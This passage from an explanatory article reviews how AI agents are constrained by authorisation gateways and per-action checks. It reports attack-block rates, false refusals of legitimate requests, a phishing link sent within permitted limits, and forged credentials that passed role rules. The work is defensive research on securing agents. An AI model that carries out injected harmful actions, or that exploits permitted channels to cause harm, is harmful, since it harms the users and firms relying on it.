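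Ali and colleagues' gateway wrongly refused calls in six tasks. Five of these tasks involved inviting a new colleague whose email address the agent had found on a web page. The gateway allows only recipients who appear in the user's request or the organisation's directory, so it could not distinguish the new colleague from a stranger.

In a separate test on simulated requests, Ali and colleagues scored each request's risk from 0 to 100 and varied the cutoff above which the system refused requests.

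| Refuse requests that score above | Attacks blocked | Legitimate requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 73.7% | 3.6% |
| 75 | 74.6% | 4.7% |
| 60 | 83.0% | 18.6% |
| 25 | 99.9% | 89.9% |

The researchers invented both the requests and the attacks, so these percentages don't predict what a real firm would experience. In their tests, lowering the threshold from 75 to 60 blocked 92 more attacks but also refused 77 more legitimate requests. That might be worthwhile for payments, where a mistake is expensive, but not for searching old emails.

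### Harm within the limits

An agent can also do harm using only actions that its limits allow. More than four fifths of the attacks that Sapien failed to rule out depended on meaning, which fixed rules can't judge. Usually the agent wrote something harmful in a file, message or answer that it had permission to produce. Some of these attacks were mild, such as making the agent say a particular sentence, but others could do serious damage. In Ali and colleagues' test, the gateway let the agent send a phishing link to a colleague, because the colleague was a permitted recipient and the gateway didn't inspect the message.

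Wei and Xiong's central claim is that authorisation, not model alignment, is "the control plane for agentic AI". Alignment means getting a model to behave as people intend, and a control plane is the part of a system that governs what the rest may do. The claim is convincing as a statement about the outer limits on what an agent can do. A firm can't confirm by inspecting a model that it will never pay the cleaning company £4,800, but it can test whether the payment service rejects a payment with no matching invoice.

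Within those limits, the result still depends on the model. A grant may let the agent write to Harlow about an invoice, but it can't easily ensure that the message is honest and polite. Wei and Xiong conclude that alignment, not authorisation, has to make an agent competent and benign.

A rough calculation shows how the two work together. If an attack fools the model 3% of the time, and the limits rule out 94% of attackers' goals, the chance that a random attack succeeds is

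0.03 × 0.06 = 0.0018, or 0.18%.

This assumes that the attacker picks a goal without considering the limits. An attacker who knows the limits will choose a goal they permit, and the chance returns to 3%. The firm then depends on the model's resistance and on limits narrow enough to keep the permitted harm small.

Some authorisation systems also rely on AI. Sapien depends on a model to translate the user's request correctly, and Beyond Zero depends on one to classify documents. Better models should therefore improve both the limits on an agent and its behaviour within them, so alignment and authorisation are less separate than Wei and Xiong's slogan suggests.

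### What entry checks still do

Per-action checks still depend on a secure login. If an outsider could log in as the clerk, the system would hold the agent to whatever task the outsider assigned. Tiffany and colleagues state that their design assumes the request really comes from the user.

Ali and colleagues found direct evidence that identity checks still matter. Eight of their 1,093 simulated attacks passed every rule about roles, tools and data because the requests looked legitimate. Six carried credentials signed with an attacker's key, and two carried credentials copied from other requests. Verifying the credentials stopped all eight, but it wouldn't have stopped an attacker who had stolen the real signing key.

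The login also identifies the initiating user, so the firm can record whom the agent was working for, which can be done through token exchange. Knowing who she is also lets the system limit what she can delegate. In the Agent Access Model, the system needs her permissions to calculate a run's limit. If the clerk can pay suppliers but not change their bank details, an agent acting for her can't change them either, even if the template allows it.

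### Using agents only for low-risk tasks

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, even with checks during the run. They recommend starting with clearly defined work and increasing an agent's access gradually. Until security practices and standards mature, they advise prioritising reversibility and containment over efficiency.

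This advice is stricter than current practice, since firms already use agents for coding and accounting. But it is reasonable for payments, because the best results above come from simulated work, and even there some attacks got through and some legitimate tasks failed.

The agencies also suggest considering whether something simpler than an agent could do a repetitive task. In the clerk's case, an ordinary nightly job could pay the 13 invoices that match the ledger, using code that an engineer has read. The agent could compare Harlow's email with the ledger and draft a question about the extra £180, but it would have no permission to send mail or create payments. The clerk would read the draft in the morning and send it herself. Harlow would wait a day longer for its money, and the agencies might still object to letting the agent read such a sensitive ledger.
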